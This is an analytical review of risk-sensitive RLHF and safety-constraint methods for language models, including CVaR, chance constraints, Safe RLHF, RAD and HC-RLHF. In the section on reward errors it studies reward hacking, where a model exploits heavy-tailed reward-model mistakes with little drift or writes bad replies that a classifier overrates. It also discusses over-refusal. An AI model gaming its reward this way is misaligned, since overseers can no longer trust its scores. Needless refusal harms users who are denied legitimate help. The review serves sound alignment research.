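A nested risk measure applies the tail calculation at each step as the model writes, instead of once to the finished reply. This can make it far more cautious than its percentage suggests. Suppose a reply is harmful only if three successive choices all go wrong, each with a probability of 10%. Harm then occurs once in 1,000 replies, and if harm scores 1 and anything else 0, the worst-10% CVaR is 0.01. A nested calculation assumes the worst 10% at each choice, so it returns 1, as if harm were certain. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measures* (2025) uses nested measures in a version of direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred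 and rejected replies without a separate reward model. Its objective raises the likelihood of preferred replies while limiting a risk-weighted form of drift at each token.

### One model with an adjustable tail

A medical service may want training to focus on a narrower tail than a story-writing service does. The method of Chaudhary and colleagues requires training a separate model for each tail size. Liu and colleagues train one model that takes the tail size as an input, so a developer can change it after training.

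At each step, the program draws 8 prompts, assigns each a tail of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and samples 32 replies per prompt. A small network predicts the reward at which the tail begins. This is the threshold in the CVaR minimisation formula, here in its form for rewards. Leaving aside a small term for drift, each reply then gets a credit of

threshold − max(threshold − reward, 0)/*s*

where *s* is the tail's share and the reward already includes the drift penalty. With a threshold of 5 and a tail of 20%, replies with rewards of 6 and 9 both get a credit of 5. A reward of 4 gets 0, and a reward of 2 gets −10. The model therefore gains nothing by making a good reply better, but it has a strong incentive to avoid bad ones.

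Liu and colleagues let one model handle all the tails by adding five small sets of changes to its attention layers. A small network mixes these sets according to the chosen tail. The additions make Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, about 1% larger. Describing the desired tail in the prompt worked less well.

They tested the method on film reviews, *RealToxicityPrompts* and a set of harmful requests in 19 categories. They trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest, with 64 replies to each test prompt. The next table compares the adjustable model with three models they trained for a fixed tail using Chaudhary and colleagues' method. Sentiment and toxicity are probabilities from classifiers, and a higher safety score means a safer reply.

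| Pythia-70M trained on | Positive sentiment, worst 20% / worst 80% | Toxicity, worst 20% / worst 80% | Safety score, worst 20% / worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 0.66 / 0.79 | 0.105 / 0.086 | 8.48 / 9.14 |
| Worst 50% | 0.45 / 0.84 | 0.174 / 0.083 | 5.75 / 9.10 |
| Worst 90% | 0.29 / 0.89 | 0.292 / 0.094 | 5.57 / 8.74 |
| Adjustable tail | 0.67 / 0.90 | 0.105 / 0.083 | 8.54 / 9.19 |

The adjustable model had not trained on tails of exactly 20% or 80%, yet it did about as well as models trained for those tails. The setting also had the intended effect. Raising it from 16% to 46% lowered the safety score on the worst 20% of replies from 8.55 to 6.12.

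The case for an adjustable tail is weaker on toxicity and safety than on sentiment. Training on the worst 10% beat training on the worst 90% in both columns for toxicity and safety, so a developer who cared only about those scores could leave the setting at 10%. Only sentiment shows a trade-off between the tail and the broader average, and the 0.10 difference in its worst-80% column is smaller than the standard deviation across five runs, which is about 0.25.

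Liu and colleagues also tried blending the next-token scores of two fixed-tail models, which did worse. To explain why, they describe a case where each model gives almost all its probability to a different reply. If both give a third, balanced reply a probability of 1%, an equal blend raises that to only about 5%, even if the balanced reply is best for an intermediate setting.

A separate language model, Gemma 4, rated safety from 0 to 10 as a check on the automatic scores. On the harmful requests, it rated the models trained for one tail higher than the adjustable model in 52.5 to 56.4% of comparisons, so using one model for all the settings probably reduces safety slightly.

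The results for larger models need an explanation before they can count as confirmation. For the original model, the model given only a written instruction and the five fixed-tail models, Pythia-2.8B's safety scores are exactly 0.05 higher than Pythia-70M's, its sentiment scores are exactly 0.01 higher, and its toxicity probabilities are exactly 0.005 lower. These differences hold in all 84 comparisons. The fixed-tail results for Llama-3.1-8B exceed those for Pythia-70M by 0.11 in 18 of 20 cases and by 0.12 in the other two. Separately trained models, whose safety scores vary by about 0.2 from run to run, would not normally differ by such consistent amounts. Independent replication would be valuable for the small model too.

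### Games between a model and itself

A reward model gives each reply a single score, even if people's preferences don't fit on one scale. A newer form of training treats alignment as a game between two copies of the same model. Both copies answer a prompt, and a preference model estimates the probability that people would favour one reply over the other. The usual objective is a high average probability of winning.

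*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaces this average with a risk measure. Suppose reply A has a 60% chance of beating any rival, while reply B has a 90% chance against two thirds of the rivals and no chance against the rest. Both win 60% of the time on average, but against the hardest third of rivals, A still wins 60% of the time and B never wins.

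At the game's equilibrium, a reply's probability is proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × exp(risk-adjusted win rate/β)

Suppose A and B start out equally likely and β is 0.2. They stay that way in the ordinary game, but with the worst-third CVaR, A becomes about 20 times as likely as B (exp(0.6/0.2)).

In the ordinary game, the two players' chances of winning always add up to one, which lets a developer find the equilibrium by training a single model against itself. Risk measures generally break this property, because each player's risk depends on different outcomes. Horwitz and colleagues prove that a version of it still holds for risk measures that shift by a constant when every payoff does, so the developer still needs to train only one model.

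In this framework, risk can be measured over prompts, sampled responses, groups of readers or rival replies. Measuring it over readers or rival replies changes the equilibrium. If it is measured over prompts or sampled responses, it changes only how training reaches each prompt's equilibrium, although this could still affect the result if training stops early or the model can't fit every prompt.

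The main version applies the risk measure to rival replies. Horwitz and colleagues report no statistically significant drop in how often their models' replies win preference comparisons. They also report better safety results, including on categories of harm held out from training, which is a harder test than new prompts from familiar categories. However, a win probability doesn't measure how bad a losing reply is, so a mediocre reply and a dangerous one could lose equally often.

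### CVaR or exponential weights

Instead of choosing a tail, a developer can give every reply a weight that rises exponentially as its reward falls. The entropic objective does this:

−(1/λ) × log(average of exp(−λ × reward))

A larger λ puts more emphasis on low rewards, as in the closely related utility that Dorka used with predicted quantiles. Horwitz and colleagues also cite a method by Sabbaghi and colleagues that adds an entropic objective to GRPO.

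Suppose ten replies earn rewards of 1, 3, 5 and seven 6s. The table shows how much a small change in each reward changes each objective.

| Reply | Average | Worst-20% CVaR | Entropic, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 | 10% | 50% | 83% |
| Reward of 3 | 10% | 50% | 11% |
| Reward of 5 | 10% | 0 | 1.5% |
| Each reward of 6 | 10% | 0 | 0.6% |
| Value of the objective | 5.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

CVaR gives equal weight to the two worst of the ten replies and no weight to the rest. The entropic objective gives some weight to all ten, with more on the worst reply than on the second worst, so it has no sudden cut-off.

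The entropic objective's disadvantage is that it is sensitive to extreme errors. If the reward model mistakenly gave the first reply −10 instead of 1, its share would rise from 83% to more than 99.999%. Its share in the worst-20% CVaR would stay at 50%, because CVaR never gives a case more than 1/*s* times its ordinary weight. The entropic objective is a better choice than CVaR if extremely low rewards reliably indicate extreme harm, but not if they are usually scoring mistakes.

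The objectives also differ in how they depend on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles the CVaR but does not change the weight each reply gets. With the entropic objective, doubling every reward changes the weights in the same way as doubling λ, so a λ that worked with one reward model may be far too strong or too weak with another. When λ is small, the entropic objective is approximately the average reward minus λ/2 times the variance, so it penalises unusually good replies as well as unusually bad ones.

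Both objectives are hard to estimate from a few samples. In a simulated game with an entropic objective, Horwitz and colleagues found that ordinary training stalled at a squared error of about 0.0001 when each step used 15 samples. A correction that continuously estimated the bias reduced the error about 50-fold. This advantage almost disappeared with 130 samples per step, but training a large language model often uses fewer.

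### What a batch contains

The tails in these language-model experiments are all wide compared with how often the harms that concern developers of popular services occur. Liu and colleagues use the narrowest, the worst 10%. They have 32 replies for each prompt, so about three replies per prompt determine the update. A worst-1% tail would contain less than one reply per prompt.

Their program samples 256 replies per step for 10,000 steps, or about 2.6 million in total. A one-in-10,000 failure would appear about once every 39 steps. It would make up only a thousandth of the worst 10% of replies, so the objective would still depend almost entirely on common, milder problems. A one-in-a-million failure would appear two or three times in the whole run.

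Training on more prompts that tend to produce harmful outputs can help by giving the model more failures to learn from. In their toxicity experiments, Chaudhary and colleagues used toxic passages for 30% of the training prompts and half of the test prompts, so their results apply to that mixture rather than to ordinary traffic. The developer also has to know in advance which prompts are likely to cause harm.

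There is little evidence that models keep their other abilities. Chaudhary and colleagues measured diversity as the share of distinct words and phrases. On the three GPT-2 tasks, risk-averse training lowered the share of distinct single words by less than 0.02 compared with ordinary RLHF, and longer phrases were about as varied or more so. But this measure doesn't show whether a model has started giving everyone the same cautious answer. The drawback was clearer with more aggressive settings. On film reviews, narrowing the final tail from 40% to 20% raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 but worsened perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

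For the harmful requests, neither the safety score nor Gemma 4's rating measured helpfulness, so a model that refused everything could do well on both. The wide settings don't necessarily make replies more useful. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to poison someone, and the model refuses at every setting. At the worst-80% setting, it adds that a licensed professional should supervise any attempt, which is less safe and no more helpful. To detect excessive caution, a developer would need to test harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. The developer could also give harm its own score and limit instead of relying on a single reward.

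Both studies tested the models on prompts not used in training, but from the same datasets as the training prompts. The gains may be smaller when users rephrase a request, write in another language or look for weaknesses.

### When the reward is wrong

Training that concentrates on the worst replies also concentrates on the reward model's mistakes about them. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) studied this mathematically for programs that learn from one human comparison per attempt, when an attacker can reverse some of the answers. Their upper limit on the program's total loss over *K* attempts has two main parts. The first comes from ordinary uncertainty and grows with √(*K*/*s*), and the second grows with *C*/*s*, where *C* is the number of reversed answers.

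Moving from the average (*s* = 1) to the worst-5% CVaR multiplies the first part by about 4.5 and the second by 20. These limits apply to a simplified setting with linear rewards, so a language model's actual losses could be quite different. Ni and Lai propose giving less weight to comparisons involving unfamiliar behaviour, where one false answer changes the reward estimate most. This consistently reduced losses in simulations of four kinds of attack.

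Errors at the high end of the reward scale create a different problem, because a few extremely overrated replies can make a bad model look excellent. The drift penalty is meant to discourage a model from learning to produce such replies, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail when the reward model's errors have a heavy tail.

Suppose the probability that a reply from the starting model scores above *x* is 1/*x*² for large *x*, and the highest scores are all mistakes. A new model copies the starting model 99% of the time. In the other 1% of cases, it picks a reply that scores above 10,000, which the starting model would write only once in 100 million tries. This raises the average reward by at least 100. The drift is

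0.01 × log(0.01/0.00000001) + 0.99 × log 0.99 ≈ 0.13

In a more extreme version with even less drift, the model picks a reply scoring above a million in one case out of 10,000. The average reward still rises by at least 100, but the drift is only about 0.0017. The average reward can therefore rise without limit while drift stays close to zero and the replies become no more useful.

With a light tail, the penalty works much better. If the probability of scoring above *x* were exp(−*x*), the first version would have a drift of about 100 for the same gain, nearly a thousand times as much as with the heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of a reply's true value, loosening the penalty leads to more valuable replies. The scores of the reward models they examined were consistent with light tails, so the heavy-tail result is more a warning about future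 reward models than a diagnosis of current ones.

Training on the low-reward tail blocks the form of this exploit that needs the least drift, because the worst-20% CVaR hardly changes when only one reply in 10,000 has an enormous score. But a model could still shift all of its replies to rewards above 10,000, with a drift of about 18. A penalty with a fixed β might allow that because the gain in reward would be so large, but a strict cap on drift would prevent it. The exploit is impossible when rewards have a maximum, as do the sentiment and toxicity probabilities that Liu and colleagues used. Even then, the model can learn to write bad replies that the classifier rates near that maximum.

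## How can training limit how often harm exceeds a threshold?

Training on a model's worst-rewarded replies aims to improve them, but it sets no limit on how often a harmful reply may occur. If a single reward covers both helpfulness and safety, high helpfulness can also offset some harm. A developer can avoid both problems by scoring harm separately and training the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm within a limit. The limit's effect depends on which feature of the harm scores it applies to.

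### A limit on average harm

Dai and colleagues formalised this approach in 2023 as Safe RLHF. It uses a reward model, trained on people's judgements of which reply is more helpful, and a cost model, trained on their judgements of which is more harmful. The cost is a harm score that can be negative, and a reply with a cost above zero counts as harmful. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, state the problem as

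maximise the average reward, subject to average cost ≤ 0 and drift ≤ a set amount

To keep the average cost within a limit, the training program scores each reply as reward − λ × cost, where λ sets how heavily harm counts against reward. The program raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the average is below.

Suppose 99% of a model's replies have a cost of −2 and the other 1% have a cost of 90. The average is 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × 90 = −1.08, so the model meets the limit even though it would produce ten million severe replies in a billion. Because the average is below zero, λ falls, and training puts less weight on removing the severe replies. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this offsetting "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

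A limit of zero also requires a cost scale on which zero separates harmful replies from harmless ones. Comparisons between replies to the same prompt can't set that zero point, because adding 10 to the cost of every reply leaves their order unchanged. Safe RLHF therefore adds a term to the cost model's training that pushes harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below it. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that this doesn't always work. In one of their examples, the cost model rated a refusal as unsafe, apparently because it contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical". They train their own cost model on safe and unsafe labels instead, but their limit still applies to the average cost.

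### From an average to a chance constraint

A chance constraint limits how often harm passes a threshold *t*:

P(harm > *t*) ≤ *s*

If harm scores are never negative, a limit on the average implies a weak chance constraint. A model with a mean of 0.02 can't score above 0.5 on more than 4% of its outputs, because those outputs alone would bring the mean above 0.02. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that an average can't guarantee much more than this. For any share below 4%, some distribution has a mean of at most 0.02 and exceeds 0.5 that often. A developer who wanted to guarantee a rate of one in a million through the average alone would have to hold the mean below 0.0000005, which would also rule out nearly all mild harm. If scores can be negative, as in Safe RLHF, the average guarantees nothing about how often harm exceeds the threshold.

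A limit on CVaR implies a chance constraint with the same threshold and share. The worst-5% CVaR averages the quantiles from 95% up, so it can't be lower than the 95% quantile. If the CVaR is at most *t*, the 95% quantile is too, so no more than 5% of outputs score above *t*.

A model can meet a chance constraint and still fail a CVaR limit set at the same threshold. With a threshold of 0.3 and a tolerance of 5%, models B and C both meet the chance constraint, since 2% of model B's outputs and 5% of model C's score above 0.3. Both have a worst-5% CVaR of 0.4, so both would fail a CVaR limit of 0.3. The CVaR limit is stricter because it also restricts how bad the worst outputs are. A chance constraint makes more sense if the scorer can identify unacceptable outputs but can't reliably measure how bad they are.

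### Fine-tuning with a chance constraint

Further training on a new task, known as fine-tuning, can weaken a model's safety training. Entesari and Fazlyab use a chance constraint to prevent this. Their method has four steps:

1. The developer collects safety examples, each a prompt with a safe reply, and measures how probable that reply is under the model before fine-tuning.
2. During fine-tuning, the program measures each example's degradation, which is the fall in the natural logarithm of that probability. A degradation of 0.1 means that the safe reply has become about 10% less probable.
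3. The constraint allows at most 5% of the safety examples to have a degradation above 0.1.
4. Before each update, the program checks whether the change would push the model towards breaking the constraint too quickly. If so, it makes the smallest correction that prevents this.

The count in the third step is hard to train on because a tiny change to the model usually doesn't change the count. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp, max(1 + β(degradation − τ), 0), where τ is the threshold and β the slope. With their main settings, τ = 0.1 and β = 10, the ramp equals ten times the degradation, or zero if the safe reply has become more probable.

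| Degradation | Counts as a violation? | Value of the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | No | 0 |
| 0.05 | No | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | No | 1 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 2 |
| 1.0 | Yes | 10 |

The average ramp value must be at most 0.05. Each violation has a value of at least 1, so a model that meets this condition has violations on at most 5% of examples. This condition is stricter than the original limit on the number of violations. If 1% of examples had a degradation of 0.5 and the rest had none, the average would already reach 0.05, although the original constraint would allow five times as many violations.

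The ramp also limits CVaR. An average ramp value of 0.05 means that the average degradation, counting improvements as zero, is 0.005. With a trial threshold of 0, the CVaR minimisation formula then bounds the worst-5% CVaR of degradation at 0.005/0.05 = 0.1. The same algebra holds for any slope, so replacing the count with a ramp turns the chance constraint into a form of the stricter CVaR limit.

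The correction in the fourth step is

update direction = −(task gradient) − λ × (constraint gradient)

where a gradient is the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The program calculates λ afresh for each update, and λ is zero when no correction is needed. In Safe RLHF, by contrast, λ reacts to violations that have already happened. The extra calculation roughly doubles the time each update takes.

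In theory, very small updates with exact gradients keep the model within the constraint throughout training. But the program estimates the constraint from only ten safety examples at a time, so one violation makes the estimated violation rate 10%, twice the tolerance. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a safety margin to allow for this noise.

### What happened on 700 harmful prompts

Entesari and Fazlyab ran the experiments on Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained each model on 5,000 safe replies from BeaverTails, a public dataset of prompts and replies with safety labels. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful and half from one of three ordinary tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news stories by topic or solving school maths problems.

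For the final test, each model answered 700 held-out harmful prompts from BeaverTails. A classifier gave every reply a probability of harm and flagged those above 0.4. These are the averages of three runs for Qwen-3.5-4B, with the quantiles taken across the 700 prompts:

| Task and training | Share flagged | 50% quantile | 90% quantile | 95% quantile | 99% quantile | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
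| Reviews, before fine-tuning | 35% | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 94% |
| Reviews, ordinary fine-tuning | 55% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Reviews, SafeLoRA | 36% | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 95% |
| Reviews, chance constraint | 34% | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 96% |
| Maths, before fine-tuning | 35% | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 17% |
| Maths, ordinary fine-tuning | 64% | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 63% |
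| Maths, SafeLoRA | 36% | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 14% |
| Maths, chance constraint | 36% | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 27% |

On film reviews, the chance constraint prevented the rise in harm with almost no loss of accuracy. On maths, it kept only about a fifth of the accuracy gain from ordinary fine-tuning. SafeLoRA, which edits the changes to the model after fine-tuning, had lower harm in the maths tail but lost even the accuracy the model had before fine-tuning. SafeLoRA also had a lower 90% quantile than the chance constraint on all three tasks for both Qwen models, although the gaps for the smaller model were mostly tiny. The chance constraint therefore balances harm and accuracy better on maths, but it isn't consistently the best method for reducing harm in the tail.

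When Qwen-3.5-9B was fine-tuned with the chance constraint, the classifier flagged 54 to 55% of its replies after each task, almost the same as the 54.6% before fine-tuning. But the 90% quantile rose from 0.78 to between 0.82 and 0.86. Although each rise is only about two standard errors, the quantile rose after every task. This suggests that the worst replies became somewhat worse, which the overall rate does not capture.

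The method also protects only the safety level the model had before fine-tuning, which can be poor. The classifier still flagged 34% to 79% of replies from models trained with the constraint, depending on the model and task. For two models, the share of flagged replies had risen during the initial safety training, from 43% to 55% for Qwen-3.5-9B and from 55% to 79% for Llama-3.1-8B, and the constraint then preserved roughly these higher levels.

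Starting from a safer model helped, but the constraint didn't fully preserve the benefit. Another safety-training method, Antibody, lowered the share for Qwen-3.5-9B to 22% before the maths task, but it rose to 34% after fine-tuning with the constraint. This is probably because the constraint tracks the probability of particular safe replies, and a model can keep those probable while still generating harmful ones. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that future versions of the method score the replies the model generates.

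### Requesting improvements at chosen quantiles

A developer may care about several points in the distribution, such as the worst 1% of replies for safety and the median for helpfulness. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced Quantile-Guided Alignment, which lets users request an improvement at any quantile of one or more rewards. The method adds terms to the ordinary RLHF reward to enforce these requests.

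Suppose a developer wants the 5% quantile of a safety reward to be at least 0.2. This is a chance constraint, since it requires that at most 5% of replies score below 0.2. Training can add a bonus to the reward for every reply that reaches 0.2, raising the bonus while too many replies fall short and lowering it once few enough do. A reply that improves from 0.1 to 0.25 earns the bonus, but one that improves from −50 to 0.1 doesn't, so the worst replies may not improve. Adding a constraint at the 1% quantile would cover more of the tail, but any finite list of quantiles leaves part of the tail below the lowest one.

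Wang and colleagues tested the method on conversation and code generation. They report significantly better quality in the tails they targeted, with overall performance maintained.

### Comparing the whole distribution with a reference

Instead of choosing a few quantiles, a developer can try to make the new model safer than an existing one at every quantile, which would give it first-order dominance. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, call their version of this idea Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). The reference is the model before RLHF, and the constraint is

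∫ max(*q*_ref(*u*) − *q*_new(*u*), 0) d*u* ≥ κ, with *u* running from 0 to 1

Here *q*_ref and *q*_new are the two models' cost quantiles, and κ is the required total improvement, set to 10 in the experiments. The integral adds up the gaps between the quantiles wherever the new model is safer. Weights can make some quantiles, such as those in the worst 5%, count more.

The constraint doesn't guarantee dominance, because the integral ignores every quantile at which the new model is worse. Suppose every reply from the reference model has a cost of 0, while the new model has a cost of −20 in 99% of replies and 200 in the rest. The total improvement is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, so the new model passes. Putting all the weight on the worst 5% doesn't prevent this:

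| Measure over the worst 5% | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, which the constraint counts | (0.04 × 20)/0.05 | 16 |
| Deterioration, which it ignores | (0.01 × 200)/0.05 | 40 |
| Change in worst-5% CVaR | 40 − 16 | 24 higher |

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the change in any such weighted risk equals the deterioration minus the improvement, so their guarantee of lower risk holds only if the deterioration is small enough. They say the deterioration typically approaches zero during training, but the constraint doesn't require this. In its exact form, the constraint doesn't even reward reducing the cost of 200 to 150, because the new model would still be worse than the reference at that level. The version used in training smooths the comparison between neighbouring quantiles, which may provide some incentive for such reductions.

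Experiments on Qwen2.5-3B tested RAD with seven sets of quantile weights, using BeaverTails prompts and a cost model to judge whether each reply was safe. The starting model gave safe replies 55% of the time, and Safe RLHF raised this to 93%. RAD reached 97% with the CVaR weights and 92% with equal weights on all quantiles. With nearly all the weight around a single quantile, it reached only 88%, and results varied widely between runs.

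Compared with Safe RLHF, the version with CVaR weights had a lower cost in the tail but a higher average cost. This trade-off is good evidence that the choice of weights changes which part of the distribution improves. However, as in Dorka's experiment, the same model guided the training and judged the results.

### High confidence in an average

HC-RLHF, a 2025 method by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, addresses a different weakness of Safe RLHF. A model may seem to meet the limit on average cost during training only because of a lucky sample. HC-RLHF therefore sets some prompts aside for a final test and trains the model under a stricter limit, adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. It then uses the reserved prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a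 model.

At a 90% confidence level, the method should return a model that breaks the limit in at most 10% of trials. This never happened in 30 trials with a small model. By the Clopper–Pearson calculation, zero failures in 30 trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 9.5% on the failure rate, just enough to support the 10% guarantee.

That guarantee doesn't cover the tail. The model with costs of −2 and 90 would typically pass a test on 4,000 replies, with an upper bound of about −0.9 on its average cost. The stricter limit during training discourages such a wide spread of costs, but the final test doesn't require a small spread. The bound also assumes that the average of the test costs is roughly normally distributed, which can be a poor approximation if a few extreme costs dominate the average.

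A developer could use the same kind of final test for a chance constraint by counting the replies whose harm exceeds the threshold. By the rule of three, confirming a limit of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 replies, with none above the threshold.

### When can training change the tail?

Training may be unable to satisfy a constraint on the tail. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, studied this in simulated robots controlled by reinforcement learning programs, not in language models. In the locomotion tasks, a robot had to move well without exceeding a speed limit. In the navigation tasks, it had to reach goals or push objects while avoiding many hazards.

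Each attempt lasted up to 1,000 steps, and its cost was the total number of violations. Tetteh and Fleming called a program safe in the tail if its worst-10% CVaR was no higher than 25. They tested several methods, including OQ-SAC, which predicts quantiles of future cost and penalises actions with high predicted costs in the upper tail. The table shows OQ-SAC's average results on four of the eight tasks. Returns measure task success, but their scales differ between locomotion and navigation.

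| Task | Return | Mean cost | Worst-10% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (locomotion) | 2,877 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Walker2d (locomotion) | 1,617 | 2.4 | 10.7 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | 1.2 | 99 | 397 |

OQ-SAC was safe in every run on three of the four locomotion tasks and in nearly every run on the fourth, but it was never reliably safe on a navigation task. On PointPush1, a navigation task, the mean cost was within the budget of 25, but the CVaR was eight times the budget. Stronger constraints didn't solve the problem on PointGoal1, another navigation task. Tetteh and Fleming tried four types of constraint there, some of which targeted the tail directly. As the constraints became stronger, the return fell towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130.

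The OQ-SAC results suggest that training can control the tail when the program can often complete an attempt both safely and successfully. OQ-SAC was safe in all of its HalfCheetah attempts and 99.5% of its Walker2d attempts, with high returns in both. On PointGoal2, its safe attempts achieved almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe attempts succeeded, but they made up only 7% of all attempts, and controlling the worst 10% would require safe behaviour in far more.

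A constraint on the tail wasn't always necessary. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, a version of OQ-SAC that penalised average cost was also safe in every run. Ordinary methods with stricter limits on average cost produced safe locomotion programs too, although Tetteh and Fleming tested these only once per setting. This suggests the task mattered more than the choice between an average and a tail constraint.

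The explanation is still tentative because every success came from locomotion and every failure from navigation, so some other difference between the two could be responsible. Tetteh and Fleming tried to separate these effects by changing the number of hazards in PointGoal1. The CVaR rose from 41 with one hazard to 177 with eight and 397 with sixteen, but the result for two hazards didn't fit this pattern, and none of the settings was safe. They also ran each setting only once and calculated each CVaR from only the ten worst of 100 attempts.

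Unlike the navigation programs, a language model can refuse almost any request, but too much refusal makes it less useful. The maths results with SafeLoRA show a similar problem, where harm stayed low but the model failed to learn the task.

### Usefulness and new prompts

The methods differ in what they limit and how much they reduce usefulness, but every limit depends on the prompts used to set it.

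| Method | What it limits | Effect on usefulness | Why new prompts can break the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average cost | Serves as the comparison for HC-RLHF and RAD | A higher share of risky prompts raises the average |
| HC-RLHF | Average cost, with a stated confidence | Won 55% and lost 30% of helpfulness comparisons with Safe RLHF | The confidence bound assumes the same prompt distribution |
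| Chance-constrained fine-tuning | Share of safety examples that degrade too far | Little loss on film reviews, large loss on maths | New prompts may not resemble the safety examples |
| Quantile-Guided Alignment | Chosen quantiles of one or more rewards | Overall performance maintained | A different mix of prompts moves the quantiles |
| RAD | Total improvement in cost over a reference model | Similar to Safe RLHF with four sets of weights, lower with three | The improvement may be smaller on other prompts |

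HC-RLHF's result suggests that a stricter limit on the average doesn't have to make a model less helpful, though it comes from only 100 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. In RAD, the CVaR weighting gave the highest share of safe replies but was one of three weightings that reduced helpfulness. RAD used a reward model to score helpfulness in these comparisons, so the scores may not match what users would prefer.

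Like a CVaR limit, a chance constraint can still provide a bound after a limited change in the mix of prompts. If at most 5% of replies exceed the threshold during testing and no kind of prompt becomes more than twice as common in deployment, at most 10% will exceed it there. The bound doesn't cover kinds of prompt that were absent from the test.

Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests they had not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two replies was less harmful. RAD with exponential weights, which emphasise the tail, beat Safe RLHF in 28% of comparisons and lost in 20%, with the rest tied. With CVaR weights, it won 29% and lost 25%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. With equal weights, it won 38% and lost 40%. Emphasising the tail may therefore help on unfamiliar prompts, although win counts don't measure severity.

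When a system chooses among replies after training, its limit on harm still depends on the prompts used to set it. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and use a small calibration set of prompts to find a suitable penalty weight λ for harm. The system can then draw several replies to each new prompt and return the one with the highest value of reward − λ × harm score. They warn that λ may be wrong if deployment prompts differ from the calibration prompts. A developer can recalculate λ without retraining the model, which makes it easier to adapt when the prompts change, but the limit still applies only to the average harm score.
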